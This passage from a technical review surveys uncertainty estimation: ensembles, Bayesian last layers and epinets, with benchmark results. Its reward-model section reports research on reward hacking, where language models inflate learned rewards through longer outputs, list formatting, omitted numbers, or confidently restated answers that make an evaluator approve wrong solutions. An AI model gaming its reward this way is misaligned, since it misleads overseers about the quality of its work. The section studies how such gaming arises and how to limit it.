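Only the policy update combines the networks' outputs, maximizing their mean minus four or eight standard deviations. For most tasks, the best settings also included a mild version of CQL's penalty.

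The hardest tests used recordings of a simulated four-legged robot wandering through a maze. The agent had to learn to walk from one corner to the opposite one, with a reward only near the goal. There were two kinds of recording, "play" and "diverse". IQL was the best earlier method on these mazes.

| Maze and recording | CQL | IQL | MSG, 4 networks | MSG, 64 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, diverse | 84.0 | 62.2 | 76.6 | 81.8 |
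| Medium, play | 61.2 | 71.2 | 83.0 | 89.6 |
| Medium, diverse | 53.7 | 70.0 | 83.0 | 88.6 |
| Large, play | 15.8 | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
| Large, diverse | 14.9 | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |

Ensembles of 4 and 64 networks trained with shared targets both failed completely on the mazes, although their code differed from MSG's by only two lines.

The contrast was weaker on the running and jumping robots. MSG did equally well with 4 networks and with 64. A shared minimum matched MSG with 4 networks, but with 64 it got much worse on 7 of 12 datasets. This is hard to reconcile with An and colleagues' success with hundreds of networks on similar tasks. One possible explanation is that they adjusted the ensemble size to each dataset, and some needed no more than five networks.

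According to Ghasemipour and colleagues, larger ensembles help when the data contain varied behaviour, as in the mazes. If the data contain only expert actions, the networks have no examples of bad actions from which to predict their results, and the agent needs a separate penalty for taking actions unlike those in the data.

Ensembles that needed less compute did not work as well. Training 64 separate networks was about a ninth as fast as training one, while training one shared network with 64 output heads was nearly as fast. But the shared network and two other low-compute designs failed on the mazes under most settings.

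### Ensembles of reward models

Language-model developers face the same problem when they train a model to give responses people prefer. They collect pairs of responses, ask people which response in each pair is better, and train a reward model to predict these choices. They then optimise the language model for a high predicted reward. Reward hacking occurs when the language model raises the predicted reward without giving responses that people would find better. The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) stresses that a reward model must be reliable on the responses that optimisation produces, as well as on those already labelled.

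Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether ensembles provide this reliability. They pretrained the T5 language model five times, changing only the random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preference data, using a different seed each time, giving 25 reward models for each task and model size. From these they built two kinds of five-member ensemble. Members of a pretraining ensemble had different pretraining seeds, while members of a fine-tuning ensemble shared one pretrained model and differed only in their fine-tuning seeds.

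The reward models' scores needed a common scale before they could be combined. Comparisons determine only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so each model could add its own constant to both scores. The minimum or median across models would then be meaningless. To prevent this, Eisenstein and colleagues added a training term that kept the sum of the two scores close to zero.

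All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 responses to the same prompt, they chose different ones more than half the time.

The ensembles improved the results of this kind of selection. For summaries of forum posts, a larger reward model compared the selected summaries with ones the same language model produced without selection. It preferred the selected summaries 85.3% of the time when a single reward model chose them, 87.3% when a fine-tuning ensemble did, and 90% when a pretraining ensemble did. The larger model was trained on the same preference data, so it could share the smaller models' mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used a separate language model as a judge, and it too preferred the ensembles' selections to those of single models.

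Reinforcement learning moves the language model much further from its starting point. With single reward models, the score from the larger reward model often fell while the training reward kept rising. This also happened in many runs with fine-tuning ensembles, but with pretraining ensembles it happened only when the reward models were the smallest size. The separate judge found more reward hacking than the larger reward model did.

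The plain average of the members was usually the best rule or close to it. Penalizing disagreement by subtracting the standard deviation made only a small difference, and taking the minimum was generally worse. One would expect this if the members shared most of their remaining errors.

Eisenstein and colleagues found several such errors in models trained against pretraining ensembles:

- In an assistant trained to be helpful, the share of answers formatted as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50%.
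- Summaries trained for quality doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong.

The individual reward models generally led to the same changes. In the preference data, for example, people chose slightly longer summaries slightly more often, and all the reward models extended this pattern far beyond the lengths they had seen. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that other methods that ignore distance from the training data, including epistemic neural networks, may fail in the same way.

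Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, reached a more favourable conclusion about penalties. Their five reward models shared one language model, but each had its own small set of trainable weights, and a diversity term encouraged these sets to differ. When they optimised the average score on a summarization task, quality still declined after a point. Subtracting the standard deviation of the five scores from the average removed the decline.

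The setting was easier, however, because a larger reward model both supplied the preference labels for this task and scored the results, so the test could not detect errors that human labels might have introduced. Zhai and colleagues also warn that the penalty may discourage good responses that differ only slightly from the training data.

### Unbiased members, shared bias and outside evidence

A theorem from 2026 states the conditions under which averaging works. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, studied the policy that best balances reward against distance from the original language model. It changes the original probability of each response y according to its reward:

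π(y) ∝ π_base(y) · e^(r(y)/λ)

where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away. If a reward model overrates a response by 0.5, the response gains an extra factor of 2.7 before normalization when λ is 0.5, and an extra factor of 148 when λ is 0.1. Errors therefore matter much more when optimization is strong.

Suppose the developers train n reward models independently, and the models' errors would average to zero in an infinitely large ensemble. Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that a policy optimized for the mean score then approaches the ideal policy's true reward, with a gap that shrinks as 1/√n. If the reward models share a bias, the policy instead converges to the one that is best for the biased reward as the ensemble grows.

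Even when the members are unbiased, the theorem gives little indication of how many are enough. The bound includes a constant that can be as large as e^(2R/λ)/λ, where R is the largest possible reward. For R = 1 and λ = 0.1, that is nearly five billion. Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran no experiments with ensembles, so it is unknown how close practice comes to this worst case.

Afrin and Shihab measured how much independent evidence real reward models provide. They audited ensembles of up to four models and found that four reduced the error only as much as about 1.5 independent models would have, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.56. The true correlation may be lower, because they measured errors against the scores of another learned model, and any noise in those scores looks like an error that all four members share.

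A second audit used school mathematics problems, whose answers a program can check. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and the reward models picked one. An ensemble of five reward models picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single models did (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8), and its scores overstated the quality of the chosen answers less. But choosing by the ensemble's average score gave a correct answer on only 10% of the test problems, although about 40% had a correct answer among the candidates. Neither penalising disagreement nor using the minimum score was reliably better than averaging. The language model solved only 3% of the problems on a single attempt, so these results may not apply to stronger models.

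Longer optimization can remove the benefit altogether. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter language model on the same kind of problem without giving it the correct answers. The reward was the log probability that an evaluator, at first the model itself, would answer "yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%, but with further training it collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to repeat its final answer and state that no other conclusion was possible, which led the evaluator to approve wrong solutions.

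Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the verdicts of the model itself and three models from other developers. The reward became smoother, but accuracy collapsed late in training as before. These four evaluators differed much more than Eisenstein and colleagues' five versions of T5, which shared a design and training objective. Even so, the model found arguments that most of the four evaluators accepted. The experiment did not test whether a penalty for disagreement would have helped.

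A small amount of outside evidence did help. When Rentschler and Roberts gave the evaluator the correct answers to 10% of the problems, accuracy remained stable throughout the longer training, and with only 1% it declined slightly. Mathematics is a favourable case because the correct answers are known. For an open-ended task, someone would have to judge the optimised model's responses, since the original preference data contain few like them.

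## Bayesian last layers: a probability distribution over the final weights

A Bayesian last layer puts a distribution over only the final layer's weights, so it needs just one backbone, and a formula gives its epistemic uncertainty directly. But the formula depends only on the backbone's features, so the method is vulnerable to feature collapse.

### Bayesian regression on a network's features

Let φ be the list of d features that the backbone computes for an input. The final layer predicts a quantity y, such as the payoff of an action, as a weighted sum of the features plus noise ε with variance σ²:

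y = wᵀφ + ε

Before any data arrive, each weight has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ². This is the prior. Write Φ for the matrix whose rows are the features of the training cases, and **y** for the list of their outcomes. Bayes' rule turns the prior into a new normal distribution, the posterior, with covariance S and mean w̄:

S = (ΦᵀΦ/σ² + I/τ²)⁻¹

w̄ = S Φᵀ**y** / σ²

The prediction for a new input is then also normal:

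mean = w̄ᵀφ

variance = φᵀSφ + σ²

The term φᵀSφ is the epistemic part of the predictive variance. It comes from uncertainty about the weights and shrinks as cases with similar features accumulate. The term σ² is the aleatoric part, which more data does not reduce. A cautious agent can score an action by the lower confidence bound w̄ᵀφ − κ√(φᵀSφ). If σ and τ are both 1, the subtracted term has the same form as the penalty that Jin and colleagues analysed for fixed features.

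Suppose a network has two features, and σ and τ are both 1. All 100 training actions have features (1, 0), and their average payoff is 0.8. The posterior variance is then 1/101 for the first weight and still 1 for the second, because the training cases contain no information about it. A new action with features (1, 0) has a predicted payoff of 0.79 and a weight-based variance of 1/101. One with features (0, 1) has a predicted payoff of 0 and a variance of 1. With κ = 2, the scores are 0.59 and −2, so the agent chooses the familiar action.

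The variance also depends on the size of the features. An action with features (0, 0.1) lies in the same unfamiliar direction, but its variance is only 0.01, about the same as for a familiar action.

### Four ways to fit the distribution

When the network predicts a quantity, an engineer can train it as usual, freeze the backbone and apply the formulas exactly. This requires one pass over the data and inverting a d × d matrix, which takes time proportional to d³. Each prediction then takes time proportional to d².

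Training the backbone and the last layer together is harder because the gradient of the usual objective requires the whole dataset and a matrix inverse at every step. That objective is the marginal likelihood, the probability of the training outcomes averaged over the prior. Fiedler and Lucia (2023, *Improved uncertainty quantification for neural networks with Bayesian last layer*) avoided the inverse by treating w̄ as one more variable to optimise, and proved that this does not change the best solution. They also tuned one number on validation data to improve the variance for inputs that require extrapolation. In a simulation study, their method gave the test outcomes a higher probability density than regression on fixed features did.

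The exact formulas don't work for classifiers, because the softmax makes the posterior non-normal. The last-layer Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a normal distribution whose mean is the trained weights and whose covariance is the inverse of a curvature matrix H. H measures how sharply the loss rises around the trained weights. In a yes-or-no classifier, each training case with predicted probability p adds p(1 − p)φφᵀ to H. The approximation needs no retraining, but it describes the loss only near one solution. With C classes, the full matrix has (Cd)² entries, so engineers often keep only one d × d block per class.

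A Gaussian-process output layer applies a Gaussian process to the backbone's features. Its variance returns to the prior value when an input's features are far from those of all the training cases. The computation usually grows as n³ for n training cases. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) reduces this to m²n by summarizing the data with m artificial cases. Ten artificial cases were enough for CIFAR-10, and a pass through the training data took 107 seconds instead of 103.

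SNGP approximates the Gaussian process with a finite number of random features, which makes it a Bayesian linear model. When van Amersfoort and colleagues trained it on 1,000 points, its intervals were wide in a region without data, but after a million points they were as narrow there as in regions full of data. This happened because, with a finite number of features, enough points from other regions determine every weight. The same can happen to any Bayesian last layer once its training points cover all the feature directions.

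The variational Bayesian last layer learns w̄ and S by gradient descent, along with the backbone. Harrison, Willes and Snoek (2024), in *Variational Bayesian Last Layers*, derived an objective for it. For regression on n cases, training maximizes

(1/n) Σ_i [log N(y_i; w̄ᵀφ_i, σ²) − φ_iᵀSφ_i / (2σ²)] − KL/n

where N is the normal density and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the learned distribution from the prior. The first term rewards accurate predictions, and the second shrinks S in directions that the training inputs cover. The KL term pulls S back towards the prior in every other direction. In the two-feature example, the best S again has variances of 1/101 and 1.

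For classifiers, Harrison and colleagues use a looser bound, which also requires no sampling in training. The computation per case is proportional to d² for each class, or to d if S omits correlations between weights. *probly* (2026), which presents a software library for uncertainty estimation, uses full covariances for CIFAR-10 but omits correlations for the much larger ImageNet. To make a prediction, it draws 100 sets of logits and treats them like the members of an ensemble. This takes little computation because the backbone runs only once. The covariance also sets how much the samples differ, whereas the separately trained heads that Gillis and Spadon studied can converge to the same function.

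### When the backbone discards the difference

Suppose the agent in the two-feature example meets an unfamiliar action that should have features (0, 1), but the backbone maps it to (1, 0), an error called feature collapse. The variance falls from 1 to 1/101 and the predicted payoff rises from 0 to 0.79, so the agent's score for the action rises from −2 to 0.59, the same as for a familiar action. None of the four fitting methods can correct this error, because they all start from the same features. More data about familiar actions makes it worse by lowering the variance further, to 1/10,001 after 10,000 cases.

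Van Amersfoort and colleagues showed that training on the marginal likelihood can itself cause collapse. The loss includes the logarithm of a determinant that shrinks as the features of the training cases become more alike. With two training cases and unit noise, for example, the determinant is 4 if their features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), but 3 if both are (1, 0). Once the fit to the outcomes stops improving, training can still reduce the loss by making the features more alike.

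To measure the damage, van Amersfoort and colleagues trained two earlier Gaussian-process designs on CIFAR-10 and used their uncertainty to separate the CIFAR-10 test images from photographs of house numbers. With unconstrained backbones, one had an AUROC of 0.498, no better than chance, although it classified 93.6% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly. The other scored 0.876. With backbones constrained to preserve distances, the two scored 0.959 and 0.958. These figures overstate the effect of the constraint, because the constrained and unconstrained backbones also differed in architecture. An ordinary softmax network with the newer architecture and no constraint scored 0.932.

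*BaCOUn* (Guénais, Vamvourellis and colleagues, 2020) traces a further problem with classifiers to what training rewards. A Bayesian classifier is uncertain about a point far from the training data only if its plausible last layers put that point on different sides of a class boundary, so some of those boundaries must enclose the training data. But a backbone trained to separate two groups of points may need only one feature, the signed distance from a line between them, and no weighting of that feature can produce a boundary that encloses either group.

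Confidence can even increase with distance. Suppose the weight on this feature has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. As the feature grows, the logit's mean and standard deviation grow in proportion, so the mean stays four standard deviations above zero. Despite the growing variance, the averaged probability rises towards 99.997%, the chance that the weight is positive.

Guénais and colleagues tested whether the features still contained the information needed to identify off-distribution points. They trained a classifier with a Bayesian last layer until it predicted the labels well, then trained a second, simple classifier to identify off-distribution points from the first one's features. The second classifier failed, but it succeeded when the first had been trained to predict both the label and whether a point was off-distribution. They conclude that the training objective causes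 the problem, not the architecture.

### Boundary data and distance-preserving backbones

To remedy this, they train the network on examples of unfamiliar inputs. A generative model learns the distribution of the training data and produces points along its edge. The network learns to put these points in an extra class, and they then fit a Bayesian last layer to the resulting features. On synthetic data, uncertainty increased with distance from the training points, much as it does in a Gaussian process. On a dataset of wines, a network trained on two quality grades had higher epistemic uncertainty about the other grades, and higher still about artificial outliers.

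The results for handwritten digits were less clear. Photographs received high epistemic uncertainty, but handwritten letters received the highest aleatoric uncertainty. An agent that defers only when its epistemic uncertainty is high could mistake a letter for an ambiguous digit. The method also relies on the generated points covering the directions from which unfamiliar inputs will come, which is much harder with large images or text than with a table of wine measurements.

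The other remedy constrains the backbone f so that distances between features stay roughly in line with distances between inputs:

a‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ b‖x − x′‖

The lower limit prevents collapse, and the upper limit keeps small changes in the input from having large effects. Van Amersfoort and colleagues build the backbone from residual blocks, which add a learned correction g(x) to their input x. They also limit how much each layer can stretch distances. If g stretches distances by a factor of at most c, the block stretches them by a factor between 1 − c and 1 + c.

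The lower limit is therefore guaranteed only if c is below 1. Van Amersfoort and colleagues set c to 3 for each layer, the lowest value that did not significantly reduce accuracy, so their network lacks this guarantee. They acknowledge that the steps that reduce an image's resolution can also break the constraint, and that the uncertainty estimates may be wrong.

The DUE method scored 0.958 in the house-number test, compared with 0.940 for SNGP and 0.967 for an ensemble of five networks. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 95.6%, slightly lower than the ordinary network's 96.2%.

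Good distances in feature space may still be a poor guide to errors. In *ShiftGuard* (2026), a measure of distance from the centre of each class did not improve detection of an image classifier's errors beyond what the classifier's confidence achieved. This may be because the two measures overlap, with a rank correlation of about 0.39. The study used a simple distance, and a better one might have helped.

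### The variational layer on standard benchmarks

Harrison and colleagues tested their layer on six small regression datasets. It had a lower log loss than an ordinary network on four of them, but an ensemble did better on all six. They also trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. The table gives calibration error on familiar images and the AUROC for detecting photographs of house numbers.

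| Method | CIFAR-10: calibration error | CIFAR-10: detection | CIFAR-100: calibration error | CIFAR-100: detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.028 | 0.946 | 0.107 | 0.799 |
| Variational last layer | 0.022 | 0.969 | 0.040 | 0.849 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.010 | 0.965 | 0.210 | 0.834 |
| SNGP | 0.017 | 0.960 | 0.030 | 0.846 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.011 | 0.947 | 0.041 | 0.812 |

The variational layer detected house numbers best in both cases. The ensemble was better at telling the two CIFAR collections apart, which is harder because their images are similar. The Laplace approximation had the lowest calibration error on CIFAR-10 but the highest on CIFAR-100, so good calibration on one dataset is weak evidence of good calibration on another.

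The detection results do not directly test the weight-based variance, because Harrison and colleagues used the top softmax probability as the detection score for the variational layer, as they did for the ordinary network. They also tried a version that models the density of each class's features. It scored 0.925 and 0.767, worse than the ordinary network in both cases, although modeling densities ought to suit detection better. They note that nothing guarantees the learned densities match the true ones.

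### Tests of decisions

The experiments so far measure predictions, but Van Amersfoort and colleagues also tested deferral, on about 750 cases from the Infant Health and Development Program. The network predicted how much a treatment would help each individual, and the cases with the most uncertain predictions went to an expert. When a random 10% of cases went to the expert, DUE's typical error on the rest was 0.91. When the most uncertain 10% went instead, the error fell to 0.48. For an ensemble of five networks, the error fell from 1.14 to 0.76.

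In a harder version with covariate shift, deferring half the cases cut DUE's error from 1.63 to 1.05 (36%) and the ensemble's from 1.74 to 1.19 (32%), so under shift the two methods were about equally good at choosing which cases to defer. Most of DUE's remaining advantage came from more accurate predictions.

Harrison and colleagues tested the variational layer's decisions on the Wheel bandit problem, where Bayesian regression on neural features had already done well. In the hardest version, where the high-reward regions are smallest, the variational layer lost 24% as much reward as a random agent, compared with 38% for the best rival. Over the last 500 steps the gap was narrower, 21% against 25%, and in some easier versions a rival did slightly better. However, the agent used its uncertainty to explore rather than to act cautiously. Wheel also has only two inputs, so a backbone has little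 information to discard.

### Last layers in language models

Language model backbones are so large that running them only once per prediction saves a lot of computation. Harrison and colleagues trained small classifiers on features from OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters, to judge whether film reviews were positive. With few training reviews, variational last layers had much lower log loss and calibration error than an ordinary small network.

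In *Scalable Variational Bayesian Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Orthogonalized Low-Rank Adapters*, Xiang, Li and Lu (2026) trained the variational layer together with the backbone's adapters. Adapters are small trainable matrices that developers add to a model's frozen weights to fine-tune it with less computation. The standard kind, LoRA, tends to change the weights in only one or two directions, even when it could use eight. They used a variant called PoLAR, which keeps the directions perpendicular, and a measure of the number of directions in use rose from 1.53 to 2.86. They argue that this protects against feature collapse, but the measure describes only the change to the weights. The frozen weights may keep inputs apart even when the change has a single direction.

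They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-2-7B on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions that require common-sense reasoning. To test the effect of distribution shift, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and tested it on ARC-Easy, another set of school science questions, and on college-level chemistry and physics questions. The table gives calibration error in percentage points. The BLoB method learns a distribution over all the adapters.

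| Method | OpenBookQA | ARC-Easy | Chemistry | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 8.3 | 10.3 | 28.7 | 37.0 |
| Laplace over all adapters | 7.4 | 5.1 | 11.7 | 13.0 |
| BLoB | 5.3 | 5.1 | 13.2 | 11.3 |
| Variational last layer | 3.0 | 4.1 | 15.1 | 15.6 |
| Variational last layer, then Laplace | 2.3 | 3.9 | 10.3 | 11.1 |

The last row has the lowest calibration error in every column, but the error is more than four times as high on chemistry and physics as on OpenBookQA. The model answered just under half of the college questions correctly. If the calibration error on those questions was all overconfidence, the model's average confidence was around 60%.

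Xiang and colleagues call variational training the main source of the good calibration and the final Laplace step a refinement. That fits the first two columns, but on the college questions the Laplace step removed about 30% of the remaining error. Without that step, the variational layer did worse there than the Laplace approximation applied after ordinary fine-tuning. On Llama-2-7B, the full method had lower calibration error than BLoB on three of four datasets, but higher log loss on three of the four.

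The saving in computation is clearer. On one test set, the full method took 12 seconds, compared with 89 for BLoB and 8 for ordinary fine-tuning. Xiang and colleagues evaluated the model's predictions by accuracy, calibration error and log loss, but did not have it defer any questions.

### Whether the last layer is enough

Using a distribution over only the last layer means treating the backbone's features as correct. A distribution over earlier weights could include other plausible backbones, some of which might map the unfamiliar action to (0, 1) instead of (1, 0). There is some evidence that the earlier layers matter in language models.

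In *Bayesian Mixture of Experts For Large Language Models*, Dialameh, Rajabzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied models in which each layer contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and activates only a few for each word. After fine-tuning two such models on OpenBookQA, they applied a Laplace approximation to part of every expert. They then repeated the approximation four times, leaving out a different quarter of the layers each time.

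| Layers left out | Calibration error, Qwen1.5-MoE | Calibration error, DeepSeek-MoE |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 13.5 | 15.2 |
| Second quarter | 9.6 | 10.1 |
| Third quarter | 7.9 | 8.7 |
| Last quarter | 6.6 | 7.1 |

In their main results for the same dataset, the error for both models was about 16 after ordinary fine-tuning and just under 6 with every layer included. Leaving out the last quarter of the layers therefore lost only about 10% of the improvement, while leaving out the first quarter lost at least 75%.

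This seriously challenges the assumption that the last layer is the right place for the distribution, but it does not show that early layers hold most of the model's epistemic uncertainty. Random changes to early weights pass through every later layer, so they may alter the output more and reduce its confidence. Temperature scaling also reduces overconfidence, without providing any information about which inputs are unfamiliar. Dialameh and colleagues did not test a distribution over the last layer alone, and their experiment measured only predictions.

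Xiang and colleagues made a more direct comparison by applying the Laplace approximation to the same fine-tuned model, once to all the adapters and once to the last layer only. Using all the adapters gave lower calibration error in six of ten tests. On chemistry, the error was 11.5 with all the adapters and 14.9 with the last layer only, but on physics the last layer did better, with 13.8 against 16.1.

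In *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?*, Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026) replaced each network with a linear approximation around its trained weights, then put a distribution over either all the weights or only those in the last layer. The two versions performed about equally well on regression, classification and language tasks, but the last-layer version needed much less computation and memory. Wilson and colleagues conclude that epistemic uncertainty comes from how a network uses its features, not from the features themselves.

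Their theory supports this conclusion only in part. It analyses networks with random weights, which have not yet learned to discard information, so it cannot rule out collapse during training. The experiments on trained networks are stronger evidence, and they suggest that a Bayesian last layer loses little on ordinary benchmarks. The difference should be largest for unfamiliar inputs to which a trained backbone gives nearly the same features as familiar ones, and a benchmark average can hide those cases.

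Another option is to use information from the earlier layers without putting a distribution over their weights. In *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?*, Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025) fitted Bayesian linear regressions that predict each layer's activity from the layer before, in four language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They combined the results to predict whether the model's answer to a multiple-choice question was correct. For Qwen3-8B, this method had an AUROC of 0.829, compared with 0.650 for the top softmax probability. But a predictor trained directly on the layers' activity, with no Bayesian step, also reached 0.829, and for the other three models the Bayesian step added at most about 0.001. The gain came from using the layers' activity and from training on answers already marked right or wrong, which an agent may not have for the unfamiliar cases it most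 needs to recognize.

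## Epistemic neural networks: predictions indexed by a random input

A Bayesian last layer samples different plausible weights to get different predictions, but an agent uses only the predictions. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) therefore dropped the requirement that uncertainty be a distribution over weights in *Epistemic Neural Networks*. Their networks take an extra random input, the epistemic index, and each value of the index gives one complete set of plausible predictions.

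### One interface for many methods

An ordinary network computes an output f(x) from an input x. An epistemic neural network computes f(x, z), where the index z comes from a fixed distribution that the designers choose. If the output changes with z, that variation represents the network's epistemic uncertainty. A cautious agent can draw 100 indices, compute an action's value under each, and subtract a multiple of the values' standard deviation from their mean.

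Most of the methods covered so far fit this form, as Jeon, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Epinet for Content Cold Start*, illustrate:

- An ordinary network ignores the index, so f(x, z) = g(x).
- In an ensemble of N networks, z is a whole number from 1 to N, all equally likely, and f(x, z) = g_z(x), the output of network number z.
- In dropout, which switches off random parts of a network, z is a list of zeros and ones that says which parts stay on.

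A Bayesian last layer is also an epistemic neural network. If z is a vector of independent standard normal variables, then f(x, z) = (w̄ + S^½ z)ᵀφ(x) has exactly the distribution given by the formulas in the previous section. Osband and colleagues proved that any Bayesian neural network can be expressed as an epistemic neural network, but some epistemic neural networks do not correspond to any distribution over the original network's weights.

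A method can fit the form of an epistemic neural network and still estimate uncertainty poorly. Jeon and colleagues point out that dropout's variance stays above zero no matter how much data the network is trained on, so it can't be measuring uncertainty that comes from a lack of data.

### Joint predictions

Suppose one coin is fair, and another is equally likely to have two heads or two tails. Each has a 1/2 chance of landing heads on the next toss. The chance of ten heads in a row is 1/1024 for the fair coin but 1/2 for the other, because a two-headed coin always lands heads. A joint prediction for several tosses can therefore distinguish the coins even though a prediction for one toss can't.

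An ordinary network has no way to express the difference. It can only multiply its separate predictions, which gives 1/1024 for both coins. An epistemic neural network multiplies the predictions within each index and then averages over indices:

P(y₁, …, y_n) = E_z [ p(y₁ | x₁, z) · … · p(y_n | x_n, z) ]

For the fair coin, every index predicts heads with probability 1/2, so the probability of ten heads is 1/1024. For the other coin, half of the indices predict heads with certainty and half predict tails, so the average probability of ten heads is ½ · 1 + ½ · 0 = 1/2. If that coin lands heads ten times, the log loss of this joint prediction is 0.69, compared with 6.93 for the ordinary network.

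*Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) applies the same point to a decision problem. An agent repeatedly chooses among A actions. All but one give a reward of 1 or 0 at random with equal probability. The last action gives either 1 every time or 0 every time, with equal probability. The best plan is to try the last action once and keep choosing it if the reward is 1. An agent that predicts only one reward at a time makes the same prediction for all A actions, and its expected loss grows in proportion to A.

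A cautious agent needs the same information but uses it to avoid uncertain actions instead of exploring them. Every action has an estimated payoff of 0.5, but the standard deviation across indices is 0 for the random actions and 0.5 for the last one. Subtracting one standard deviation gives lower confidence bounds of 0.5 for the random actions and 0 for the last, so the agent never tries the last action unless someone tells it that action's payoff.

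Osband and colleagues proved that a network can have a low log loss on single outcomes and still lead an agent to act no better than chance. They also proved that a network with a low joint log loss leads to nearly optimal expected reward in any decision problem with bounded rewards. This second guarantee is an average over randomly drawn inputs, so it does not cover an agent that searches for inputs on which the network is wrong.

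### The epinet

Osband and colleagues' own design, the epinet, is a small network that engineers attach to a large one. The combined output is

f(x, z) = μ(x) + h(φ(x), z) + g(φ(x), z)

Here μ is the large base network and φ(x) is the list of features from its last hidden layer. The index z is a list of standard normal numbers, 30 of them in the largest experiment. The network h is trainable, while g, called the prior network, has random weights that never change.

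Engineers can freeze a base network that is already trained. For each batch of training cases, they draw several indices, compute the usual loss of f(x, z) for each index, and adjust h to reduce the average of these losses. Even when they train the base network at the same time, they block the epinet's error signal from reaching the base network through the features, which Osband and colleagues found made training more reliable. As with a Bayesian last layer, the base network runs only once per input, whatever the number of indices.

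The prior network supplies the initial disagreement between indices, and training removes it where there are data. Suppose a familiar action has a reward of 0.8 and the base network predicts this correctly. For two indices, the prior network adds 0.3 and −0.3. The loss is lowest when h adds −0.3 and 0.3, so that both indices predict 0.8. For an unfamiliar action, the base network predicts 0.9 and the prior network adds 0.4 and −0.4. Because h has not been trained to cancel these numbers, the two predictions remain 1.3 and 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.4. Subtracting twice the standard deviation from the mean gives the familiar action a score of 0.8 and the unfamiliar one a score of 0.1.

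This technique, known as randomized prior functions, dates from a 2018 paper on reinforcement learning. For data with noisy outcomes, Osband and colleagues add a second source of variation. They give each training case i a fixed random direction c_i and shift its outcome by σc_iᵀz, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The network then fits slightly different outcomes for each index z, as if the noise had been redrawn. They proved that in a linear model with normal noise, an epinet trained this way approaches the exact Bayesian answer as the index gets longer. This result, which they call a "sanity check", does not extend to ordinary networks.

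The loss scores one outcome at a time, although the goal is good joint predictions. This works when the input identifies what the agent is ignorant about, such as an action missing from the data. It fails for the unidentified coins in Young's experiment, where an ensemble's members all learned to forecast 50%. An epinet would also learn to forecast 50% at every index, because h would learn to cancel the prior network, and its joint prediction for ten heads would fall to 1/1024.

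### Where the data run out

Whether predictions for different indices still disagree at an unfamiliar input depends on the shape of the prior network's output. Suppose the input is a drug dose and the data cover 0 to 10 mg and 90 to 100 mg. If the prior network's output is a straight line for each index, h can cancel it at both ends with another straight line, which also cancels it at 50 mg. The predictions then agree at 50 mg, so the agent appears certain about a dose that is missing from the data.

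Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, observed this failure in a synthetic regression problem. The usual prior network, a small network with random weights, was nearly linear over the range they studied. Disagreement vanished in the gaps between clusters of training points, as it did for an ensemble of ten networks with no prior.

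Their replacement is a sum of cosine waves with random frequencies. It approximates a Gaussian process in which the prior values at two inputs have the correlation

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ²)

The designers choose the length scale ℓ. With ℓ = 10 mg, the correlation between the prior's values at 10 mg and 20 mg is 0.61, but between 10 mg and 50 mg it is only 0.0003. The data then provide almost no information about the prior's value at 50 mg. In Diaz-Bone and colleagues' test, uncertainty grew with distance from the data, as it should. But this requires a meaningful distance between inputs, and they acknowledge that simple smoothness assumptions may not work as well with many inputs or with learned features.

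An epinet that reads only the backbone's features is also vulnerable to feature collapse. If an unfamiliar input has the same features as a familiar one, h cancels the prior equally for both. The epinet that Osband and colleagues built for photographs is partly protected because its prior includes small networks that read the image directly, so two images with identical features can still receive different prior values.

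Designers must also choose the scale of the prior's output, which sets the penalty for an untried action much as the scale of the starting weights does in an ensemble. In the 2024 language-model study described below, researchers tried scales of 0.1, 1 and 10 and kept the one that performed best. An agent that must avoid unfamiliar actions can't choose the scale this way, because finding out which scale works would mean trying those actions.

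Value estimates raise a further problem. A value network's training targets include its own estimate for the next step, and therefore the prior. Diaz-Bone and colleagues showed that the trainable part in effect learns from the reward

r + γ·g(s′, a′, z) − g(s, a, z)

If the prior is 0.3 at the current step and −0.4 at the next, and γ is 0.99, the prior adds −0.70 of noise to the reward. The remedy is to split the trainable part into three networks. One learns values from the real reward alone, another learns to cancel the prior, and a third carries the remaining uncertainty back from later steps. On a simulated task of swinging a pole upright on a cart, this change made the uncertainty estimates better at identifying unfamiliar states and closer to the actual errors. The agent uses these estimates to explore and was not tested for caution.

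### Comparison with large ensembles

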